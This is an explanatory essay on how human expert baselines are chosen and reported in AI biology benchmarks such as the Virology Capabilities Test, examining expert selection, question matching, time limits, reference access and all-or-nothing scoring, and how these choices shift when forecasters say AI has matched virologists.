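# Which human experts an AI must match: baselines in AI biology milestones

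## What it means for an AI to match virologists on a test

The leading developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, test their new models for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of these tests are exams in laboratory biology, and the testers often compare the model's score with that of human biologists on the same questions. When the model scores higher, people say that AI has matched the experts. Forecasters call this a milestone, meaning a stated level of AI performance that serves as a sign of risk. By 2026 the best models had reached this milestone on several biology tests. How worrying that is depends a good deal on who the experts were and how they took the exam.

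A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, marked in a fixed way so that people can compare different models. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, uses the word only for closed questions that a computer marks. A human baseline is the score of a group of people on the same test, which becomes the score for the AI to match. Without a baseline, readers can't tell whether a score of 40% is good or bad, because that depends on how hard the questions are. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading the quality of AI benchmarks, awards full points for human performance only if a benchmark's makers report the human score and explain how they obtained it. The explanation should include whether the people were an average group or an expert one.

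A resolution criterion is the written rule that decides whether a forecasting question came out yes or no. Without one, two people could bet on "Will AI match expert virologists by 2027?" and both claim to have won. To make it a forecasting question, someone has to write down which test, which virologists and which score.

### Why forecasters use a test score

Forecasters want to know the chance that somebody will cause an epidemic with help from AI, but such epidemics are too rare for them to estimate it by counting cases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If both figures are correct, the chance of ten years without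 such an epidemic is about 97% at the lower risk and about 86% at the higher one. A decade without one is likely either way, so observers would learn little from it about whether the risk had risen fivefold.

Researchers could instead give untrained people a laboratory and an AI model and see how far they get. Ho and Berg think such trials are probably necessary to answer the most sceptical critics, but they note that the cost makes it hard to repeat a trial for every new model. A benchmark takes far less effort to run again. They consider benchmarks the only evaluations in current use that make it easy to compare results numerically, over time and between companies. That suits a forecaster, who needs a question that other people can settle later even if they agree only on the rule for settling it.

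These tests are convenient, but their scores are only loosely connected to the risk. Ho and Berg argue that a model that does badly on biology benchmarks probably adds little danger, but that a good score is "highly ambiguous" because exam questions almost never capture the complications of real work. Mueller and Donoughe, two leaders of the organisation behind the best-known virology test, also call the step from benchmark scores to real-world risk an open question in their review of the year, *SecureBio AI* (2026). Specialists dispute whether the test covers the skills a weapons developer would lack.

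### How SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers troubleshooting in virology experiments. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation that works on catastrophic biological risks, published it in April 2025 with the Center for AI Safety. Experiments with viruses often fail for reasons that no textbook covers, and a researcher who gets stuck will typically show a colleague some pictures of cells and a few pages of the lab notebook and ask what to try next. The colleague's advice draws on tacit knowledge, know-how that is hard to put in writing. The test's designers wanted to find out whether a language model could give such advice.

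To collect questions for SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Contributors needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six on average. Sixty-eight virologists submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work. Other experts then reviewed and edited each question double-blind, so neither side knew who the other was.

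To remove questions that were easy to look up, the team then had people without expertise in the field try them using web search, and discarded the ones they could answer. Review, editing and this filter eliminated more than a third of the submissions, leaving 322 questions. Of these, 221 include an image and 101 are text only.

Each question opens with a scenario in which an experiment has gone wrong or produced a puzzling result, and the person or model taking the test has to work out what happened or what to do about it. Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, describes the task as deciding which factors in the experiment to change and which are irrelevant. The questions also exist in an open-ended form, but they usually come with a list of statements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models,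 the list has four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. This all-or-nothing scoring is one reason even very good scores on the VCT look low to anyone used to school exams. Cai names the restriction to a single exchange as a limit of the test, since real troubleshooting usually takes several rounds.

SecureBio excluded general methods of molecular and cell biology from the VCT because it wanted to test virology in particular. It also excluded a small portion of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test covers methods with dual-use potential, which serve medical research but could also serve someone who wants to do harm, along with closely related methods. All of them are standard techniques in daily beneficial use, and SecureBio states that the VCT does not measure hazardousness as such. A high score therefore shows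 skill in methods related to the dangerous work, and skill in the dangerous work itself has to be inferred. SecureBio considers that inference reasonable because troubleshooting advice applies equally well to benign and worrying methods.

SecureBio says the answer key for each scenario reflects the consensus of a few virologists about the right solution. An expert with a low score has often disagreed with that small group, which is not quite the same as being wrong in the lab. The team found that individual experts were worse at identifying the consensus than it had expected, and that the leading models were surprisingly good at it. It suspects a "wisdom of the crowd" effect, in which the models have learned from the remarks of many specialists in papers, online forums and patents, while a single virologist has only one career to draw on. The team also found a few cases in which models consistently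 disagreed with the key, and it began to ask how to measure progress once expert answers are no longer a reliable standard.

A revised edition, VCT-V2, also came out in July 2026. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, of which 172 require images. Reflection tested its model only on the other 107 and reports that experts scored 21.1% on them. A claim that a model "beat virologists on the VCT" can therefore refer to either edition, with or without the image questions. Even before the revision, developers reported the test in different ways, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found.

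### The scores of April 2025

For the human baseline, SecureBio gave each virologist the questions that fell within their stated areas of expertise. None of them had written or reviewed the questions they received, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary from the Center for AI Safety's side of the project. They could use the internet. The 36 experts scored an average of 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%.

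One cannot simply subtract the first figure from the second. The experts' average comes from many small, specialised selections of questions, while o3 answered the whole test. SecureBio therefore made a second comparison, in which it marked the model on the same questions that each expert had answered and counted how many experts it beat. On that count o3 outperformed 94% of them. This share is the model's percentile. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the 81st percentile and an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 75th. (AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th, a difference too small to matter.)

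The team then looked back at older models and found that Gemini 1.5 Pro had been the first to beat the median expert. Google released that model in February 2024, 14 months before anyone published the measurement. A forecasting question about when AI *reaches* the level of the median expert would therefore have had a different answer from one about when someone *shows* that it has.

These scores are now history. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8%, the highest result that SecureBio had observed on the VCT.

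### The milestone as a rule

Almost every claim that AI has matched the experts on a test has the same form underneath. A group of people, G, takes the test under certain conditions, C, and its n members obtain the scores x₁ to xₙ. Someone chooses a statistic, S, which turns those scores into a single number, for example their average. If *a* is the AI's score, the milestone resolves yes when

*a* ≥ S(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ).

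Anyone using the inequality has to specify G, C, S and n. G might be anyone with a biology doctorate, only virologists, or only virologists who have worked with the method in question. C covers the time allowed, the reference works and websites available, and how answers are marked. S might be the average, the median, the best individual score or the score several experts reach by combining their answers. The size of the group, n, often depends on the budget. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, calls for developers to disclose how they recruited the human sample, how the participants performed and under what conditions they worked. It cites the complaint that some reports place a model "above human average" without making clear which humans they mean.

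An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Five virologists, A to E, score 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45% on a test, and an AI scores 28%.

| Group and conditions | Statistic | Mark to reach | AI at 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | Median | 20% | Passes |
| All five | Average | 24% | Passes |
| All five | Best expert | 45% | Fails |
| Only C, D and E, who specialise in the methods on the test | Median | 30% | Fails |
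| All five, with extra time that adds ten points to each score | Median | 30% | Fails |
| Only A, B and C, because recruitment stopped early | Best expert | 20% | Passes |

The AI is the same in every row, and each row could be headlined "AI tested against expert virologists". The last row is perhaps the most misleading because it looks like the strongest result. The AI beat every expert in that study only because the two people who would have beaten it never took the test.

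These differences in the mark also affect the date when an AI reaches it. If AI scores on the invented test rose by ten points a year, a forecasting question that used the best of the five experts' scores would resolve two and a half years later than one that used the median, because the best score is 25 points higher. Two forecasters who agreed completely about the pace of AI progress could give answers that far apart because each had a different statistic in mind.

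Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals, because models decline to answer some questions about viruses on safety grounds. In OpenAI's own run, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8% on the VCT, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio excluded refused questions and got the 57.8% above. All three scores are far above the experts' average, so the choice of rule doesn't affect whether GPT-6 Astra matches the experts, though it could for a model that scores close to that average.

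The VCT results show a real gap like the invented one. Gemini 1.5 Pro had outscored the median expert by its release in February 2024. In April 2025, the leading model, o3, still scored below about one expert in seventeen. A year later, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it outscored every expert who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. A forecasting question about the median virologist and another about the best one would have resolved at least 14 months apart, even though both relied on the same test and the same experts.

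## Who is counted as an expert, and in which specialty

Testers use "expert" for people with different backgrounds, including doctoral students, PhD holders and professionals in biosecurity policy. An AI that outscores one of these groups might score below another on the same questions, so anyone who writes a resolution criterion has to decide which people count as experts.

### Entry rules in the published baselines

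The criteria for counting someone as an expert differ considerably between the baselines from SecureBio, OpenAI and the British government. OpenAI's baselines appear in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for two models that anyone can download and run. The government's appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The table shows how each organisation described its experts when it presented the scores, and which details it left out that a reader would need.

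| Test | Who the experts were | Missing details |
|---|---|---|
| VCT, question writers (SecureBio) | At least one year of graduate research, just under six on average | How many had finished a doctorate |
| VCT, test takers (SecureBio) | "Expert virologists" with self-declared areas | Degrees and years of experience |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version (OpenAI) | 19 PhD scientists with over a year of laboratory work | Disciplines |
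| TroubleshootingBench (OpenAI) | 12 "independent PhD experts" | Disciplines and years of laboratory work |
| Virology troubleshooting (OpenAI) | An "average human baseline" | Everything about the people |
| Biology and chemistry questions (UK AI Security Institute) | PhD holders or "equivalent professionals" | How many of each |

A human baseline depends on who answered the questions, but SecureBio and OpenAI both describe the question writers in more detail. For TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write up procedures they had used themselves. It then had 12 other PhD experts answer the questions. OpenAI does not state what these experts had studied, or whether any virologists among them were given the virology questions.

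Some of the people who wrote questions for the VCT presumably also took the test, since SecureBio kept people from answering questions they had written or reviewed. The writers' qualifications are therefore at least some guide to those of the test takers. Writers did not need a doctorate. In an FAQ for people who wrote laboratory questions, SecureBio gives someone "pursuing a doctorate" as an example of who qualifies, so a second-year PhD student could qualify.

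The UK AI Security Institute sets a higher bar in the cybersecurity part of its report, where only people with at least ten years of professional experience count as experts. It calls people with one to three years apprentices and people with three to ten years practitioners. On that scale, the average VCT question writer would be a practitioner, and one who only just met the entry rule would be an apprentice. The two scales needn't match, because a year of doctoral research may well teach more than a year in an ordinary job. Still, a reader who sees "expert level" in both fields could easily assume that it means the same thing.

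The institute defines experts more loosely in biology. Its two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each have more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of computational tools and general knowledge. In the main text, it attributes the human baseline to PhD holders in relevant topics. In a figure caption, it adds "equivalent professionals", such as people with four or more years in biosecurity policy, who may know a lot about regulation but very little about laboratory troubleshooting.

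The institute puts the biology baseline at 38%. Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the group worked in policy and scored 20%, while the laboratory scientists scored 42.5%, for an average of 38%. Removing the policy professionals would raise the baseline by 4.5 points. The best models of 2025 would still exceed it, since they scored roughly 61%, about 60% above the original baseline. But the date when models first passed the baseline, which the institute places at the beginning of 2024, could be later.

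The virology row in the table is harder to interpret. OpenAI reports a human average of 40% on 350 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, while SecureBio reports 22.1% on the published VCT. Differences in the questions, the marking or the people could explain the gap, but OpenAI's description is too short to show which. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* points out that Google gave no human score when it reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on an early variant of the VCT.

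Researchers who reuse another team's baseline also tend to leave out details about the experts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give expert scores of 22.2% on the VCT, 31.0% on a test about human pathogens and 32.5% on one about molecular biology. They explain that the experts had not seen the questions before and could not ask colleagues or an AI for help, but that explanation doesn't include the experts' degrees or years of experience. They do list the education of each of their ten novices in the same question-and-answer tests, including one bachelor's degree in film.

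They also cite *Toward Comprehensive Benchmarking of the Biological Knowledge of Frontier Large Language Models*, a 2025 study by Dev, Teague and colleagues from RAND, an American research institute. The citation appears in a long list of works on models that match or exceed human experts, and the list doesn't describe RAND's expert group. A forecaster who wanted to use that group as a baseline would have to copy the rule for who could join it from RAND's methods into the resolution criterion, because other forecasters would learn very little from the phrase "the experts in the RAND study".

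### Matching the questions to the expert

No virologist is an expert in all of virology, even one who meets a strict entry rule. A person may spend ten years on one family of viruses and never use the methods for studying another. SecureBio therefore gave each virologist a matched subset, the VCT questions in their declared areas, and compared the AI with each virologist on that subset.

Let Qᵢ be the questions given to expert *i*, h(Qᵢ) the expert's score on them and a(Qᵢ) the AI's score on them. The AI's percentile is the share of experts for whom a(Qᵢ) > h(Qᵢ). Each expert is compared with the AI on the same questions, so it doesn't matter if one expert's subset is harder than another's.

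Headlines often use a simpler comparison between the AI's score on the whole test and the experts' average on their subsets. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, evaluated 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text-only part of the VCT. This is a ratio of averages, and even when such a ratio is high, many individual experts may have outscored the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% on the whole VCT, about one and a half times the experts' average, but a quarter of the virologists did at least as well as the model on the matched subsets.

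The choice of questions can change whether an AI outscores an expert. In an invented example, a virologist scores 35% on questions inside her specialty, which make up a fifth of the test, and 12% on the rest. An AI that scores 25% on both kinds outscores her on the whole test, where she averages 16.6%, but not on the questions in her specialty.

| Questions used | Virologist | AI | Higher score |
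|---|---|---|---|
| Her specialty, for both | 35% | 25% | Virologist |
| The whole test, for both | 16.6% | 25% | AI |
| Her specialty for her, the whole test for the AI | 35% | 25% | Virologist |

Her score on the whole test is 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 12 = 16.6%. More generally, if her specialty makes up a share *s* of the test, she scores 12 + 23*s* percent. She beats the AI only when *s* exceeds 13/23, or about 57%. Few virologists could claim more than half of a broad test as their specialty, so the AI would normally win on the whole test and lose on the matched subset, even though neither's ability has changed.

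The mixed comparison in the last row gives the same result as the matched one only because this AI is equally good at everything. Suppose it scored 25% on the whole test but 40% on her questions, perhaps because scientists have written a lot about her specialty. The mixed comparison would still put her ahead, 35% to 25%, even though the AI would beat her 40% to 35% on the questions she answered.

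Item response theory is a statistical method that can compare people who answered different questions. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, uses it to find out what newer AI models can do that older ones could not. The method estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test taker, so it could in principle correct for some experts drawing harder subsets. In its simplest form, though, it gives each person a single level of ability, so it can't represent the two levels of the virologist in the example.

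### Which match is fair

The argument for narrow matching is that it tests experts in the areas they know. SecureBio wanted to know how virologists do on the methods they count among their top competencies, rather than on any virology method. When Cai reports that GPT-4o matched the median virologist "in their narrow area of expertise", the qualification makes the result stronger. Beating an influenza specialist on questions about influenza is much harder than beating the same person on an unfamiliar group of viruses, and an AI that does it has probably matched something that took years to learn.

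The argument for broad testing is that a laboratory project usually needs several methods, and no single virologist masters them all. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's announcement describes taking problems to several colleagues during a PhD, each of whom had spent between two and twenty years on variations of one technique. An AI can answer questions about all of these techniques. For someone with no colleagues to ask, that breadth may matter more than whether the AI beats each specialist at their own technique.

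Broad testing is unfair to the experts, however, if the AI is supposed to replace a department of specialists, because it compares the AI with each specialist alone. Imagine five virologists like the one above, each a specialist in a different fifth of the test. Each scores 16.6% on the whole test, so the AI beats all five with its 25%. If they pass each question to the person who specialises in it, the department scores 35% and beats the AI. The AI beats the individuals only because the rules stop them from consulting colleagues, which virologists normally do when they get stuck.

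The department's 35% is also the average of the five matched scores. Similarly, if the matched subsets in the VCT together cover the test fairly evenly, the experts' average of 22.1% estimates how a department of such people would score by sending each question to one specialist. It is then reasonable to compare that average with o3's 43.8% on the whole test, as long as the claim is about a department. The comparison is a poor guide to how many individual virologists the AI can beat.

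The matched count seems the better rule for judging whether AI has reached the level of a specialist. The whole-test score, with the department as the human baseline, is more relevant to what AI offers a person who works alone. AI Frontiers warns against setting any such baseline too high, because some real virologists would fall short of it even though they have enough skill to cause serious harm. This is an objection to using the best specialists as a threshold for safety measures, and it doesn't settle which questions the specialists should answer.

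Some tasks require more than one specialty. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, on work that needs both biology and programming, such as writing code to operate a laboratory robot. Every agent tested beat the median expert. That median depends heavily on how many of the experts had both skills, since a good biologist who rarely programs would struggle with these tasks, as would a good programmer who knows no biology.

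### Who declares, who volunteers and who is missing

Matching questions to experts' specialties depends on how accurately the experts describe their own skills. A virologist who used a method twice in graduate school might list it as an area of competence, receive questions about it and do badly, which would lower the human scores and raise the AI's percentile. A more modest colleague might list only one method and do well, but on so few questions that luck would strongly affect the score. Testers could reduce the problem by asking how many years each expert has used each method, then publishing separate scores for those above and below a set number of years.

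Recruitment also introduces bias. In its FAQ, SecureBio offered question writers payment for each question and $200 for referring a specialist who contributed at least five good ones. People who accept such offers probably differ from those who decline. They may be more curious about AI, more in need of money or more confident in their knowledge. SecureBio also notes that some employers restrict paid outside work, though it offered to find another way to acknowledge those affected. It isn't clear whether the people recruited this way are better or worse than the average virologist.

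Laboratory heads are probably scarce in these groups. The VCT's writers averaged just under six years of research experience, which suggests that most were doctoral students or had finished their doctorates fairly recently. Laboratory heads have usually worked in research for much longer. Including more of them might not raise the baseline by much, because many senior scientists spend most of their time on grants and supervision, and a junior colleague who was at the bench last week may be better at spotting why a particular experiment failed. Laboratory heads would be more likely to have an advantage in planning a research programme, which the VCT does not test.

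SecureBio used more experienced people to assess GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Three staff scientists with PhDs questioned pre-release versions of the model for about 22 hours. They had a combined 36 years of laboratory experience, or 12 years each on average, roughly twice the average for the VCT's writers. SecureBio reports that the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. It also misread some publications and defended one false conclusion until a scientist pointed out the mistake. This kind of assessment produces no human score for a forecaster to use. In addition, the model refused so often in the virological fields that two of the three scientists knew best that they found it hard to judge its knowledge.

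### World-Class Bio

As models improve, testers have a reason to look for rarer knowledge. Ellison and colleagues found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks are no longer very informative about what newer models can do, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks. SecureBio's World-Class Bio goes furthest in testing rare knowledge. Its 96 questions cover specialised biology, including experimental design, biological mechanisms and inferences from one species to another. SecureBio says that only a handful of specialists in the world have this knowledge. Test takers write their own answers, and the marking scheme lists points an answer must contain and points it must not.

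In April 2026 SecureBio gave the test to a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2%. Three earlier OpenAI models scored higher, between 56.2% and 63.2%, but those scores exclude the roughly 16% of questions that the models refused. If refusals counted as wrong answers, the best of the three would drop to about 53%.

Later scores were higher. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives a score of 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June 2026. SecureBio puts this about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored around 59%, higher than its pre-release version.

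SecureBio placed the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in the 100th percentile on World-Class Bio, but a figure caption mentions that the model did not beat one expert, who answered only two questions, both within that person's field. One would expect such a result from a test of knowledge that a handful of people hold, because few questions will fall within any one expert's true specialty. The result could also be dismissed because two questions are so few, and if the expert answered both perfectly, no model could have done better than tie.

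SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any human expert on all four of its knowledge tests, including World-Class Bio. It describes the comparison group as "PhD-level experts". That description may be adequate for the molecular biology test, which covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs. It is too broad for World-Class Bio, where almost every question falls outside the specialty of almost anyone with a biology PhD. The result means much more if the people GPT-5.6 Sol outscored were among the few who have the knowledge each question tests.

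Finding such people is difficult, partly because some of them are needed to write and review the test. The natural choices to write and review a question about very rare knowledge are among the few people who have it, and they can't then be tested on it fairly because they already know the official answer. If five people in the world could answer a question and three of them helped to write or check it, only two remain for the baseline, and the testers would have to persuade at least one of them to take part.

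## Time limits, reference material and scoring

After recruiting experts, testers must decide how long each person gets per question, what they may look up and how to mark the answers. A virologist will usually score higher with half an hour and a search engine than with five minutes and no reference material.

### What the experts could use

On SecureBio's multiple-response tests, which include the VCT, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Zhang et al. report that they could use any resource except language models and colleagues. At that pace, one person would need between 80 and 161 hours to answer all 322 VCT questions, so giving anyone the whole test was hardly practical. In an earlier test by the UK AI Security Institute, biology PhD students spent about an hour on each question and could look up anything online. The best models of 2024 did about as well as the students.

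A virologist with a failed experiment can normally think about it for a week, read papers and ask a colleague. The time limit and the ban on consulting colleagues both make the human score lower than what the same people could achieve in their own laboratories. The ban probably lowers scores more on the VCT than it would on most exams, because SecureBio chose problems that virologists expect people to fail without experienced guidance.

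The internet probably gave the experts limited help, since SecureBio had already removed the questions that were easy to look up. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with the internet but no AI scored 5.1% on the VCT, compared with the 1.6% expected from flipping a coin for each of six statements. Most of the experts' 22.1% must therefore come from knowledge they already had, or from knowing where to look and what to believe.

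LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that the research organisation FutureHouse published in 2024, favoured people because they could use tools such as web search and the models could not. In one of its tests, ProtocolQA, test-takers read a published laboratory procedure with an error inserted, learn the bad result and must say how to fix it. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique of the company's testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, points out that experts with Google scored about 79% on the multiple-choice version. The final version of OpenAI's o1-preview scored 81%. A model that matches people who have internet access, without having it itself, would probably beat them on equal terms.

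Browsing might not raise a model's score by much. In February 2025 scores from OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, the safety document for a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes reports, browsing added between one and four points on four biology tests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI study, describes the gain from browsing in the company's earlier work as substantial, so the size of the gain seems to depend on the model and the test.

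Models that browse the web also face restrictions that people may not. Anyone who finds the original version of a ProtocolQA procedure can compare it with the altered one and spot the error. Wallace and colleagues therefore blocked their models from certain websites, including one that hosts such procedures. They don't mention a similar block for the 19 scientists who supplied the human baseline. If the scientists could open those websites, the comparison favoured them.

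Pay can also affect how hard people try. Most of the novices who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff who earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. The researchers count this as a strength, because people with nothing to gain from a high score had little reason to cheat by using AI. But they also had little reason to spend extra time checking doubtful answers. The researchers describe the expert baseline's time limit and permitted resources but not the experts' pay. If the experts also earned a flat rate, some of them probably got bored and stopped early on the hard questions, which a model doesn't do.

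| Condition | Who benefits | Date when AI "matches" the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have 15 to 30 minutes a question | AI | Earlier |
| Experts cannot ask colleagues | AI | Earlier |
| Experts earn the same for right and wrong answers | AI | Earlier |
| Experts can search the web and models cannot | Experts | Later |
| Models cannot open pages that contain the answer, but experts can | Experts | Later |

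These effects work in both directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The LAB-Bench asymmetry probably changed the scores by a few points. Nobody can tell whether the VCT's time limit had an effect of similar size without testing virologists with more time.

### When people gain more from extra time

AI scores on question-and-answer tests tend to level off early as models use more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biology research, also gives results for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.5 Pro, which can use roughly ten times as much computing power per answer. The extra computing power raised the score on SecureBio's virology questions from 53.7% to 55.3% and on TroubleshootingBench by about five points, but the score on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA fell slightly. Wallace and colleagues used more computing power by having a model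 answer the same multiple-choice questions many times and taking its most common answer to each, but this didn't improve the score.

Experts often gain more from extra time than an AI does. Suppose the AI's score hardly changes after the first few minutes on a question, while the experts' average score keeps rising and reaches the AI's after *t\** minutes. The AI then passes the milestone if the test's time limit per question is shorter than *t\** and fails if it is longer.

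METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured such a crossover in *RE-Bench* (2024). It gave AI agents and 61 human experts the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agents. In 2024, the answer to a forecasting question about whether AI matched human experts on this test would therefore have depended on the time limit it specified.

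The ratios from *RE-Bench* don't apply to virology. A person with a working solution to a *RE-Bench* problem can spend another day improving it and earn a higher score. A troubleshooting question with a fixed list of statements offers less room for gradual improvement, and someone who doesn't know the method may have nothing useful to do after half an hour. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the scores of novices without AI stayed largely flat as they kept working. Experts have more knowledge to build on, so they would probably gain more from extra time than the novices did.

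The crossover also applies to agents from 2024. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol could keep searching for software vulnerabilities for several days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). An agent that can make progress for days may not level off after a few hours, so people might catch up later or not at all.

The effect on a forecast could still be large. Between April 2025 and September 2026, the best score on the VCT rose from 43.8% to 57.8%, or about ten points a year. If a two-hour limit had raised the experts' average by ten points, an AI improving at that speed would have matched them about a year later. The same system card plots the models' scores against the amount of reasoning they do, because OpenAI considers one number too crude, but the human score on the VCT is still one number for one time limit.

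### Tests too long for a human baseline

Newer biology tests often take far longer than half an hour per question. In OpenAI's GeneBench, an agent must plan and carry out a long genomics analysis, including quality control and corrections, and reach an answer that could support a decision. GPT-5.5 scored 20.4% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 21.6%. For a newer test, GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI estimates that an expert would need 20 to 40 hours, but it has not timed experts doing the work.

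The obvious reason to estimate rather than measure a baseline is the expert time required. If ten experts each spent 30 hours on each of 20 such problems, they would need 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work by one person. But an estimate of how long an expert would take is a poor substitute for a baseline, because it doesn't show how often the expert would get the right answer. Without that information, readers can't tell whether an AI that solves a fifth of the problems is far behind the experts or well ahead of them. People who know the solution to a problem also tend to underestimate how long others would take to find it.

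When testers have no human score for comparison, they sometimes ask experts what score would be worrying. OpenAI does this for two tests of biological design. In one, the model must pick the protein that binds to a target from several that look equally good. In the other, it designs DNA sequences that compete with those from a freely available program. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed thresholds of 50% correct answers on the first test and an 80% win rate on the second. By July the thresholds were 30% and 90%, based on a survey of 20 independent experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists. No model was near either threshold, so the changes did not affect the conclusions. But they would affect a forecast made in April of when a model would reach "OpenAI's threshold", because the required score was different by July.

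### What internet access means now

After SecureBio finished the VCT, it asked some of the participating virologists whether they used language models in their work. All of them said no, although almost all expected that a model that could match them on such problems would make them much more productive. An expert with a search engine and no AI therefore fairly represented a working virologist at the time.

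"Experts with internet access" no longer describes one clear set of conditions, because a Google search for a laboratory question may now return an AI-written answer above the list of websites. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the participants without AI to use the "Web" tab, which leaves those answers out. They also logged every use of AI on their own platform, but could not rule out that people used it elsewhere. AI companies have also begun to sell to the kinds of experts who would take part in a baseline. OpenAI, for example, built GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for biologists and offers it to approved research organisations. Virologists working without AI are therefore becoming less representative of their profession.

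Another problem with public tests is that their questions end up online. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found questions from LAB-Bench and from another public test, Humanity's Last Exam, posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting answers to Humanity's Last Exam early and asked participants not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. If researchers repeated an open-book baseline on a public test every year, the human score could rise even if the participants were no better at biology.

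Testers can keep the original human score or collect a new one, and in either case they can ban or allow AI. Each combination measures something different.

| Baseline | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Original score, no AI | AI progress against professionals as they worked at a fixed date | Less relevant each year to how people work |
| New score, no AI | What experts can do today without AI | Hard to enforce and increasingly artificial |
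| Original score, with AI | AI progress against experts who had the models of one particular year | Out of date as soon as better models appear |
| New score, with AI | Whether an expert adds anything to current AI | Rises with every new model |

The original score is the most useful for forecasting because it doesn't change, so a bet made on it in 2025 will have the same terms in 2027. It is a problem only if someone reads the result as a comparison with today's virologists.

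Letting experts use AI in a new baseline would change what the milestone measures. An expert who copied the AI's answer every time would tie with it, so the milestone would count as reached however weak the AI was. If experts could always correct a few of the AI's mistakes, the AI alone would not match them until it made almost none. If they often overruled correct answers, the AI would easily outscore them. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI often scored below the AI alone. The result would depend at least as much on how well people use AI as on how much virology the experts or the AI know.

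That comparison can still help in judging the risk from a particular release. Wallace and colleagues compared OpenAI's gpt-oss with models that were already available to find out how much harm releasing it would add. The equivalent human baseline is a group of people using last year's models. A baseline without any AI is better for measuring how much AI as a whole has changed what people can do.

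Reports should also make clear whether a new edition of a test has a new baseline. The 21.1% that Reflection AI reports for VCT-V2 could come from new experts who took the revised test, or from the original experts' answers, rescored on the questions that remained. In the first case the figure would describe virologists in 2026, and in the second the group from the original study on a slightly different set of questions.

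### All-or-nothing scoring

Under all-or-nothing scoring, someone who misjudges one statement gets no credit for the question. If they judge each statement correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, their chance of getting credit for a question with *k* statements (four to ten on the VCT) is *p*ᵏ.

| Accuracy on each statement | Score with 4 statements | Score with 6 | Score with 10 |
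|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 37.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| 87% | 57.3% | 43.4% | 24.8% |
| 91% | 68.6% | 56.8% | 38.9% |

With six statements, the three rows come close to the real scores of the average expert (22.1%), o3 (43.8%) and GPT-6 Astra (57.8%). In this simple model, a nine-point gap in accuracy per statement, from 78% to 87%, is enough to double the score, so o3's result is not evidence that it knew twice as much about virology as the experts did. The ratio also depends on the number of statements. With the same accuracy per statement, o3 would score about one and a half times as high as the average expert on four statements and three times as high on ten.

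A nine-point gap still isn't trivial. The modelled expert gets 22 statements in 100 wrong and o3 gets 13, about two-fifths fewer mistakes. The ratio of scores exaggerates the difference, but the experts are behind on either measure.

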